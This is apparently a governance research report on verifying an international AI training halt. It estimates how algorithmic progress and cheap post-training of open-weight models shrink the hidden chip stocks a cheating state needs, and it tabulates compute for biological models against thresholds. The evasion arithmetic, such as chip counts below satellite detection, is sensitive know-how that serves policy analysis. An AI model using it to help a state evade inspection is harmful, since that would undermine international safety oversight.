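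On the same capability scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so better methods alone would account for a little over half of that rise. Kaplan goes further, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that better training methods let models become more capable with the same compute or less, according to a report in Taiwan's 自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

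Algorithmic progress may also have accelerated since these estimates were made. In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so these figures do not isolate the rate of algorithmic progress. But they are a reason to doubt that rates from older data still apply, especially as AI now does part of the research.

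Pre-training loss also doesn't measure gains from post-training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the two models are 0.74 units apart, or about 1.3 years of progress at the frontier. Epoch AI's best guess, when it tries to account for post-training, is that the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It presents this as a personal judgement that could change from one day to the next.

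Several other published figures are close to threefold or fourfold a year, but they do not all confirm one another, because they do not all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the compute requirement halves every six to eight months. Two are for training compute, and the third is for the cost of running a finished model.

### How long a hundredfold gap would last

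Suppose a state cheats under a halt while no one else advances, and it receives every improvement in methods. Its hidden chips provide a hundredth of the compute it needs. They become sufficient once methods have improved a hundredfold, which takes 4.2 years if methods improve threefold a year, 2.6 years at sixfold and 2.0 years at tenfold. Across Epoch AI's 80% interval, the time ranges from 1.2 to 6.6 years.

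The same arithmetic shows how quickly the inspectors' task gets harder. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. The table shows how many chips could match that run in 100 days as methods improve.

| Years after the halt begins | Chips needed at threefold a year | Chips needed at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,700 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 810 |
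| 3 | 1,100 | 130 |

If the compute requirement falls sixfold a year, the number needed drops below 10,000, near the limit of satellite detection, after seven months and below 1,000 in less than two years. If it falls threefold a year, reaching those levels takes about one year and about three years.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of verification. When the compute requirement falls, inspectors can still track new chips and watch declared ones, because they deal with each chip individually. If the requirement fell far enough, a state could also build a secret factory for simpler chips. But the factory would be larger than the data centres inspectors would already have to find, so the search for data centres would still fail first.

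The calculation holds only if other actors' capabilities stay the same. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Heim, Pilz and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling compute requirements. More actors can train a model of a given performance (the access effect), and each actor gets better performance from the compute it already has (the performance effect). Large developers therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread to other actors.

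If the agreement lets lawful developers keep adopting better methods, a cheater with a hundredth of their compute stays about as far behind them as before. The cheater can still reach a capability that is dangerous regardless of what other states have, and the closing time indicates when. Under a halt, the same improvements also take the cheater past the frontier.

### Gains that depend on the size of the run

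The compute requirement may fall more slowly for a cheater than the headline rate, because some methods help large training runs more than small ones. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−α with an old method and as C^−β with a new one, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. The compute-equivalent gain then grows in proportion to C^(1−α/β). If β is a quarter larger than α, the gain rises 2.5-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute.

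Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. They trained models with up to 29 million weights. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. By extrapolation, the gain at 2017 training budgets was about 77-fold.

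Most of the other changes they tested helped by less than a factor of two, and their combined benefit did not grow with size. The changes also overlapped. At small scale, the separate gains, including the one from the Transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

Gains in training efficiency since 2012 total 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, when extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the Transformer and the switch to Chinchilla scaling from a rule that gave large models too little text. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been twentyfold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

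Part of the measured progress happened only because developers kept enlarging their training runs, which a cheater with a fixed stock of chips cannot do. The cheater's runs may also be too small to get the full benefit of a new method.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the first effect from an earlier version of the Gundlach figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, but it would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Holding compute fixed lowers the annual gain from about 3.5-fold to 1.9-fold. Even this lower rate comes almost entirely from the Transformer, and a cheater cannot count on another equally important invention.

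A different experiment gave almost the same rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Compute was held constant, so growth in training runs cannot have inflated the result. But most of the gain came from data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, so the two rates may agree partly by chance.

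| Estimate | Evidence | Gain a year | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical fit to language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability scores and training compute | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
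| Patel and Han | Experiments at a constant 10^19 FLOP | 1.9-fold | 7.3 years |
| Epoch AI | Judgement, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2.0 years |

The low figures in the table may not apply to frontier training. Epoch AI objects that the Gundlach results extrapolate from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, lists many techniques that the experiments left out but recent Chinese models use, such as new ways of dividing a model into specialised parts. Neither experiment covers reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which would be surprising if most progress depended on ever larger runs.

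Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that growing compute probably inflates AI companies' own figures only slightly. He asks whether AI that improves its own methods could cause runaway progress with a fixed number of chips, a constraint that a covert programme shares. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3×10^25. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of growing compute, it should run the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP. If matching the resulting model with 2025 methods would take 2.5×10^25 FLOP, the real gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

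The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements. Studies that compare methods a decade apart have a much larger bias. Even small annual corrections accumulate, however, so a hundredfold gap closes in 3.8 years if the compute requirement falls 3.3-fold a year, but in 5.0 years if it falls 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses how the companies calculate their figures, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

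Davidson's correction is for a developer that stays at last year's frontier, but a covert project may be much smaller. How much of the gain from new methods it loses depends on its size. With 20,000 chips, a state could perform about 7×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, close enough to current frontier runs to get nearly the full gain from a new method. With 200 chips, it could perform only about 7×10^23 FLOP in the same time. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a technique gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10^25. If the gain rises by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a project at 10^23 FLOP would get a gain of about 2.4-fold. Some methods work better at small scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but hurt large ones.

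For a hidden stock of thousands of chips with access to others' methods, it is reasonable to assume that the compute requirement falls two- to sixfold a year, though the reasons to expect slower progress come mostly from small models. At those rates, a hundredfold gap would take 2.6 to 6.6 years to close, and cautious parties would plan for the shorter time.

### How better methods reach a cheater

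Published research is the easiest source to use and the hardest to cut off. Patel and Han used only public recipes and data, so any state could have achieved the full 44-fold gain without doing its own research. Chinese developers also published many of the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two leading models of their time. An agreement could stop further publication, but everything already public would remain available.

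Leading developers keep their most valuable methods secret, so the published record may understate the methods a state could obtain by espionage or hiring. When the evaluation group METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

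A state that obtains a developer's private methods through a leak could get the efficiency gain all at once. If those methods are a year ahead of the public ones and the annual efficiency gain is sixfold, the state can do with about 5,000 chips what previously took 29,000. Inspectors who count chips would see no change. The state might still need the developer's data and engineers to use the methods well, so the immediate gain could be smaller.

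Without publications or leaks, the cheater has to do its own research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With the same labour as a leading company but a hundredth of its research compute, a covert project would progress about an eighth as fast. If the company's methods improve sixfold a year, the project's would improve only about 1.25-fold. A hundredfold gap would then last about 20 years, compared with 2.6 years if the project could use the company's methods. The exponents are rough, but the difference shows how much a cheater gains from other people's research.

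### Limiting research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban some AI research for this reason. The draft caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years, a run at the cap could achieve what takes 2.4×10^26 FLOP with today's methods. The parties could keep lowering the cap, but the sites they needed to detect would eventually be too small to find. If a ban held improvement to 1.3-fold a year, a run at the original cap would match only 3.7×10^24 FLOP of today's training after five years, and a hundredfold gap in compute would take more than 17 years to close.

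backslashN raises the same problem with the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would allow developers to publish their methods. As backslashN understands it, publication was supposed to be safe because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit the methods. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may be already.

Forethought argues that a research ban is less necessary if most gains from new methods appear only in larger runs, because a strict cap on training would already slow progress. Gundlach and colleagues add that such methods are hard to recognise in small experiments, so a cap also makes them harder to discover. But training efficiency rose 44-fold in six years at a constant 10^19 FLOP, a large gain that a cap alone would not have prevented.

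Forethought expects a ban to be less effective if training runs keep growing, because large runs make good methods more obvious. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers would almost certainly notice it. Forethought's example of continued growth is *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, which would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing the improvement of methods.

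A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a researcher can develop an idea with very few chips and pass it on in conversation, which satellites can't detect. Verification proposals contain little about this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include a register of chip locations, but only two include monitoring of where AI researchers work, both with Scher as first author.

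Rules on research compute would be easier to check than rules on ideas, because inspectors could use the same records they use to check training. Tadepalli thinks his results support rules on research compute. These rules would slow lawful research, leaving a cheater less to copy, but they would not directly affect experiments on hidden chips.

Limits on a model's measured performance have a similar weakness. Kaplan explains that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Unlike a cap on FLOP, a limit on loss automatically accounts for better methods. However, according to Lorica, Anthropic sees two problems with such a limit. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Inspectors also cannot measure the loss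 of a model they don't know about.

The objection from freedom of research concerns who a ban would harm. Methods that make a dangerous model cheaper to train also make useful ones cheaper, which matters most to universities and poorer countries. A ban would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary work in statistics, mathematics or computer engineering, and then restrict what people classed as AI researchers may study and publish. This would affect open societies more than a state that already runs its laboratories in secret. Scher and colleagues concede, in a passage that Forethought quotes, that prohibiting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They consider it necessary to prevent superintelligence, so the objection has much less force for those who share their view of the danger.

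If a ban failed unnoticed, inspectors could also end up looking for stocks of chips that were too large. If they assumed that methods were improving only 1.3-fold a year, after three years they would be looking for about 13,000 chips. If methods had kept improving threefold a year, a cheating state would need only 1,100.

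## Training results on improving a permitted model with little compute

A state that trained a model from scratch on 20,000 hidden chips would be almost two years behind a leading company. It could do better by starting from a permitted base model, meaning a trained model that the agreement allows it to hold and use. The compute-intensive pre-training would already be done, so the state would need its hidden chips only to improve the model.

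*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such improvements. It reviewed techniques such as training a model to use a web browser, or having it write several answers and picking the best. For each technique, it estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. The gain was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for some. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

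If the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a fivefold gain equals about eight months of progress and a twentyfold gain about 14 months. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. Different techniques also helped with different tasks, so the gains do not simply multiply. Developers now apply many of these techniques before releasing a model, which leaves less for a cheater to add.

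### DeepSeek-R1

The first detailed accounts of how much compute reinforcement learning takes came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in Nature in September 2025, lists the chip time used to develop R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek started from its own V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, and used H800 chips, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed.

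DeepSeek first made a trial version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which took 101,000 chip-hours. Creating example answers took another 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. The total of 147,000 chip-hours would cost $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek trained both models on 512 chips, for about 12 days in all.

Pre-training the base model took about 2.66 million H800-hours, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, or 18 times as much as the additional training. With that small addition, R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest of a mathematics test's five levels rose from about 55% to 90%. Its accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there.

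The $294,000 excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a smaller model and the cost of the base model, which was about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A state with a permitted base model would not have to pay for that model but would still need to run experiments.

R1's post-training took 5.5% as much chip time as its base model's pre-training, and the share is smaller still in FLOP. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing out attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. At 10% utilisation, R1's post-training comes to about 5×10^22 FLOP, or 1.6% of the 3.3×10^24 FLOP that the six-operations rule gives for the base model. A treaty limit expressed in FLOP would therefore understate how many chips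 post-training occupies relative to pre-training.

### Costs in 2026

Until around September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. New methods for training reasoning models then made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training. The amounts that developers have disclosed since then vary widely. The table counts all training after the original pre-training and converts chip time to H100-hours based on each chip's 16-bit speed.

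| Model | Starting point | H100-hours of further training | Share of all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | Developer's own model | 1,300 | 1.6% of chip time |
| Indic-first model | Existing model | 53,000 | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 147,000 | 5% of chip time |
| Thomson | Qwen3.5-397B | about 200,000 | Not disclosed |
| Beam (reinforcement learning only) | Developer's own model | about 17 million | about 80% of chip time |
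| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Not disclosed | about 75% of compute |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Not disclosed | 85% of compute |

At the low end, *EngGPT2* reports using about 4,000 of 250,000 A100-hours for post-training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 35,000 H200-hours of continued pre-training, which extends the original training with new text. Fine-tuning on examples took another 17,000 hours and reinforcement learning took 763. These figures exclude tests and discarded runs.

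A project by Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London is the closest published parallel to what a cheating state might do. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that its developer had already post-trained. They never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips, equal to about 830 H100s. The final run lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000. They judge the starting model to be broadly level with the frontier of November 2025, and report that the improved model beat models released as late as June 2026 on many tasks. They estimate that their training matched up to seven months of progress by the world's best-funded companies.

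Seven months may be a fair estimate of the gain in the professional work that the project trained for, but it overstates the gain in general capability. The average score across 24 tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, but about half of that rise came from two tests, one of political neutrality (51.5 to 97.3) and one of work with long documents (53.0 to 75.3). The score for multi-step legal work also rose, from 70.6 to 85.7, while coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9 and mathematics fell slightly.

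The final run was also a small part of the expense. Chen and colleagues put the total development cost at about $40 million, including staff, experts and experiments. Most of that went to research and engineering that they can reuse. The total is almost 90 times the cost of the final run, but still little for a government. The technical team had no more than 36 people.

The American company Cursor, which makes programming software, used far more compute to improve an existing model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company took the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5, continued its pre-training on text consisting mostly of computer code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used to train the final model. Handy AI's *Model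 Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the compute for the next version, which starts from the same base.

Cursor has not published a FLOP total, but a rough minimum can be estimated. Training Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, used 32 billion weights for each of 15.5 trillion fragments of text, which took about 3×10^24 FLOP. If training K2.5 took at least as much, Cursor added at least 9×10^24 FLOP for Composer 2 and 1.7×10^25 for Composer 2.5. The Composer 2.5 figure is over 300 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

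### How returns change with compute

DeepSeek and Cursor each report one model's development, which cannot establish how much another tenfold increase in compute would add. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this systematically, using more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They set aside 1,000 problems, and every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. They fitted the average share of correct answers, R, with an S-shaped curve:

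R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the paper's best method, B was about 2. At that value, a run achieves 80% of the possible gain with twice C_mid, 94% with four times C_mid, and 99% with ten times C_mid.

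To test whether the curve could predict a larger run, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training and then extended the run to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction. The predicted ceiling for their best method was 0.61, with an error of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Other published methods had lower ceilings, so the limit depends partly on the developer's skill. It also depends on the starting model, since a larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

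*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives inspectors less reason to expect a cheater's gains to level off soon. It finds that the S-shaped curve and a log-linear one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, both fit the observed data almost perfectly. The plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the compute that most researchers have. In mathematics, forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute used for fitting, but they varied more in coding and planning. Microsoft AI (2026) also reports long log-linear improvement for MAI-Thinking-1, which it trained without distilling any other company's model. Such gains could therefore continue under a halt, even with no stronger model to copy.

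On the available evidence, the parties could not safely assume that a ceiling would stop a cheater. The 0.61 ceiling applies to one small model and one set of mathematics problems, and nobody has published a comparable ceiling for a frontier model on strategically important tasks.

Better pre-training also raises the performance a model can ultimately reach. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found this in models with 20 million weights, and concluded that reinforcement learning should receive a larger share of compute as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model and finds instead that this share should rise at first and then fall, with pre-training always receiving the largest share. Neither result comes from models near frontier size, so they are a weak guide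 to how a state should divide its hidden chips between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

### Chips and days for a post-training run

The formula for training compute also gives the chips needed for post-training. At 10% utilisation, one H100-equivalent yields 8.6×10^18 FLOP a day.

| Run | H100-hours | Rent at $2 an hour | Chips to finish in 30 days | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 20,000 chips |
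|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 280,000 | $560,000 | 390 | 12 days | 14 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | 3,900 | 116 days | 6 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 28 million | $56 million | 39,000 | 3.2 years | 58 days |

All these figures halve at 20% utilisation and double at 5%. The shortest times are unrealistic because the model has to finish many of its attempts before the program can learn from them, and adding chips does not shorten a single long attempt.

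The table may also overstate the chips required. Chen and colleagues report 4.6×10^23 FLOP for their final run, more than six times what the run's chip time would yield at 10% utilisation. Their run included ordinary training on text, which keeps chips busier, and they may count FLOP differently. Even so, the parties should not set a limit that relies on a cheater using its chips inefficiently.

A data centre with 1,000 chips could supply 10^24 FLOP in about four months, almost 20 times the compute estimated for DeepSeek-R1. Satellite images do not reliably reveal data centres with fewer than 10,000 chips. The lowest estimate of what a state could hide today is 20,000 chips, which could supply the minimum compute estimated for Composer 2.5 in about 100 days.

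### New abilities or better use of old ones

Whether such a run would matter depends partly on what reinforcement learning does to a model. Many researchers argue that it mostly makes the model more likely to choose solutions it could already find. They compare the average success rate of a single attempt with best-of-K, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in K attempts. If only the average rises, training has made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. For example, if training raised a model's success rate on a problem from 10% to 81%, one attempt by the trained model would be about as likely to succeed as at least one of 16 independent attempts by the original.

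While training Composer 2, Cursor found that both measures rose on problems it had kept out of the training set. This suggests that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. The evidence comes only from programming, where software can check answers and Cursor had a large supply of realistic tasks.

Greater reliability could be enough to make a violation significant, however, because a failed attack may alert the defenders.

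The base model still limits what post-training can achieve. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave three versions of a model different amounts of continued pre-training and then identical reinforcement learning, and the versions that predicted code better also finished with better scores. Cursor's later decisions fit this pattern. The company built two models on the same base, and *Composer 2.5* announces that it is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute.

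But a developer can keep improving a model for a long time before reaching the limit. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved its models for 18 months through post-training alone.

Those gains required steadily more compute. Khatri and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. DeepSeek could greatly improve a model for $294,000, while other developers now spend more on post-training than on pre-training, because DeepSeek started with a model that had received almost no reinforcement learning of this kind. On a log-linear curve, each tenfold increase in compute gives the same gain. Adding 10^23 FLOP therefore gives slightly more than one such gain to a model that has already received 10^22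 FLOP, but less than 0.5% of one to a model that has received 10^25.

A small hidden stock of compute would therefore do little for a finished frontier model on tasks its developer has already trained it for, but it could do more for specialised abilities. Qwen3.5-397B was already a finished reasoning model, and Thomson still improved greatly at legal work because its developers trained it on material that the original developer had not emphasised. A state seeking a specific forbidden ability could make similar gains with similarly little compute if it had suitable data and some way to score the model's attempts. Small violations are thus more serious when the danger lies in a narrow skill than when a state has to surpass frontier models across the full range of tasks.

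### Which models an agreement can leave in circulation

A model is safe to leave in circulation only if it would stay below the forbidden capability after all the post-training a cheater could carry out. Testing the model as released does not show whether it would. The parties would have to choose the largest hidden stock of chips that inspectors might miss, calculate how much post-training compute it could supply, and test the model after a supervised run of that size. The run would be about 9×10^23 FLOP for 1,000 chips over 100 days, and about 1.7×10^25 FLOP for 20,000 chips. A model that failed the test would be a forbidden model, and the testers would have to keep it secure.

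Without such tests, the parties could require a margin. Chen and colleagues claim gains of up to seven months of progress, which equals about 8 points on the Epoch index at the current rate. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. These two cases suggest a margin of 8 points for a model that has already had extensive post-training and 22 for one that has had little. Both numbers are rough, and an average score could miss a large gain in one dangerous skill.

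A strong base model with little post-training may be riskier to publish than its test scores suggest, because the gains that take the least compute are still available. Outsiders also know how to get them. The *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report* describes how large-scale reinforcement learning was applied to another developer's open model, and the full recipe and software are public.

An agreement could instead let states use strong models only in monitored data centres, without holding the weights, because a state cannot train a model on hidden chips without a copy of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would keep current AI in use and set a separate limit for post-training. If its cap of 10^24 FLOP on new training runs also applied to post-training, a state could lawfully give an existing model almost 20 times as much post-training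 compute as DeepSeek-R1 received.

It is already too late to restrict the weights of the best open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. If a state could add seven months of progress to Kimi K3.1 Pro in some field, it would be about four months ahead there of a frontier that had halted on that date. The real gain might be smaller, depending on how much post-training the model has already received.

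The parties to a halt would have to account for these models when setting their limit on hidden chips. If 10^24 FLOP of post-training were enough to give a downloaded model the forbidden ability, about 1,200 chips could do it in 100 days, compared with the 29,000 needed for a new training run of 10^26 FLOP.

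## Training records of biological, cyber and military systems

The chip requirements calculated so far are for general models, which can attempt almost any task involving text. A state that wants one particular advantage might instead train a narrow system for a single kind of work, such as predicting protein shapes or flying a drone. Narrow systems usually take far less compute, so inspectors looking for general models could miss them.

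### Published training totals

More is publicly known about the training of biological models than of military ones. A protein is a chain of amino acids and DNA is a chain built from four chemical letters, so a model can learn from these sequences much as a language model learns from text. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimate in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that their 40-billion-weight DNA model took 2.25×10^24 FLOP to train. They also list training compute for two protein models, ESM3 and xTrimo. Biohub's *ESM3* likewise gives a figure of more than 10^24 FLOP for ESM3.

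The 2026 models with known figures are smaller. *ESMC 6B*, AlphaNeural's copy of the model's documentation, lists 2.37×10^23 FLOP for an openly released protein model from the research organisation Biohub. Basecamp Research's *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* describes EDEN, a family of DNA models with up to 28 billion weights and 9.7 trillion fragments of training data. The company gives no FLOP total, but the six-operations rule implies about 1.6×10^24 FLOP for the largest model. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) gives estimates for two older protein models at the small end of the range.

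The last column of the table assumes 40% utilisation. The table includes three civilian systems outside biology because they perform tasks similar to those of some military systems, and Grok 4 for comparison.

| System | Year | Purpose | Training FLOP | H100-equivalents for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | 2023 | Drone racing | at most about 10^17 | 1 chip for 4 minutes |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | Image recognition | about 3.5×10^18 | 1 chip for 2.4 hours |
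| ESM2-150M | 2022 | Proteins | 10^21 | 1 chip for 29 days |
| ProtBERT | 2021 | Proteins | 6×10^21 | 2 |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | Video game | 6.7×10^22 | 19 |
| ESMC 6B | 2026 | Proteins | 2.4×10^23 | 69 |
| xTrimo | 2023 | Proteins | 6×10^23 | 170 |
| ESM3 | 2024 | Proteins | 1.1×10^24 | 310 |
| EDEN | 2026 | DNA | about 1.6×10^24 | 470 |
| Evo 2 | 2025 | DNA | 2.3×10^24 | 650 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | General | 5×10^26 | 145,000 |

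Training Evo 2 took less than a fortieth of 10^26 FLOP. According to NVIDIA, its developers used 2,048 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about a month. A state willing to take 100 days could do the same training on 650 H100s, which would draw about 0.65 megawatts. Public satellite searches reliably detect only sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts.

These totals are approximate. For ESM3, the six-operations rule gives 4.5×10^23 FLOP, less than half the published figure, so the estimate for EDEN could also be too low. Real runs can also be less efficient than the table assumes. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that xTrimo's developers used 768 A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. This implies utilisation of about 18%, and at that rate the run would need about 390 H100-equivalents rather than 170 for 100 days. Even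 with corrections of this size, every biological model in the table would need fewer than 2,000 chips.

Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which covers more than 360 models, found that the training compute of biological models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and that growth then slowed. Using a smaller dataset, Epoch AI had found in early 2024 that compute had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. Eightfold annual growth from xTrimo would have led to a run of about 3×10^26 FLOP by mid-2026. Developers who could afford more compute have apparently not found it worth buying, though a government with different aims might.

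### The 10^23 threshold

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report their security measures and safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

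About 29 H100-equivalents could supply 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, and they would have cost just under $1 million at the chip's launch price. The next table compares this threshold with others that governments or researchers have chosen. The EU's figure comes from *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, where Halstead points out that the AI Act applies it to general-purpose models and does not specifically cover biological tools.

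| Threshold | Where it appears | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Biological models above it in the first table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | US order of 2023, biological models | 29 | ESMC 6B, xTrimo, ESM3, EDEN, Evo 2 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, cap on training | 290 | ESM3, EDEN, Evo 2 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2,900 | None |
| 10^26 FLOP | US order of 2023, all other models | 29,000 | None |

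The word "primarily" left a gap in the US order. Epoch AI gives the example of a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP on about ten trillion fragments of text. Its developer could include all roughly seven billion protein sequences in public databases and still be training mostly on text. If each protein has about 300 amino acids and each amino acid counts as one fragment, the proteins would make up about a fifth of the data. The model would then spend about 2×10^24 FLOP on biology, nearly as much as Evo 2, without triggering either threshold.

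Galactica, a language model trained partly on biological databases, was one of three publicly known models above 10^23 FLOP that Halstead counted in about 2024. Epoch AI thought it probably fell outside the biological rule because most of its training data was text. An agreement with a lower limit for biology would therefore need to count the compute spent on biological data, whatever share of the training that was. Inspectors could only do that by examining the data, which developers usually keep secret.

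### Compute as a measure of biological danger

Within one family of models, more compute helps. Biohub tested versions of ESM3 with 1.4 billion to 98 billion weights on a difficult protein-design task, and the larger versions solved harder problems. Basecamp Research found that DNA models with 7 billion weights reproduced the organisation of genes much better than smaller models did.

Comparisons between model families are much less informative. The leading protein language models take about ten times as much training compute as the leading specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold, according to Epoch AI. But the two types do different jobs, so the gap in compute does not show which is more dangerous. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* says that in several classes of biological model, larger models do not consistently outperform smaller ones.

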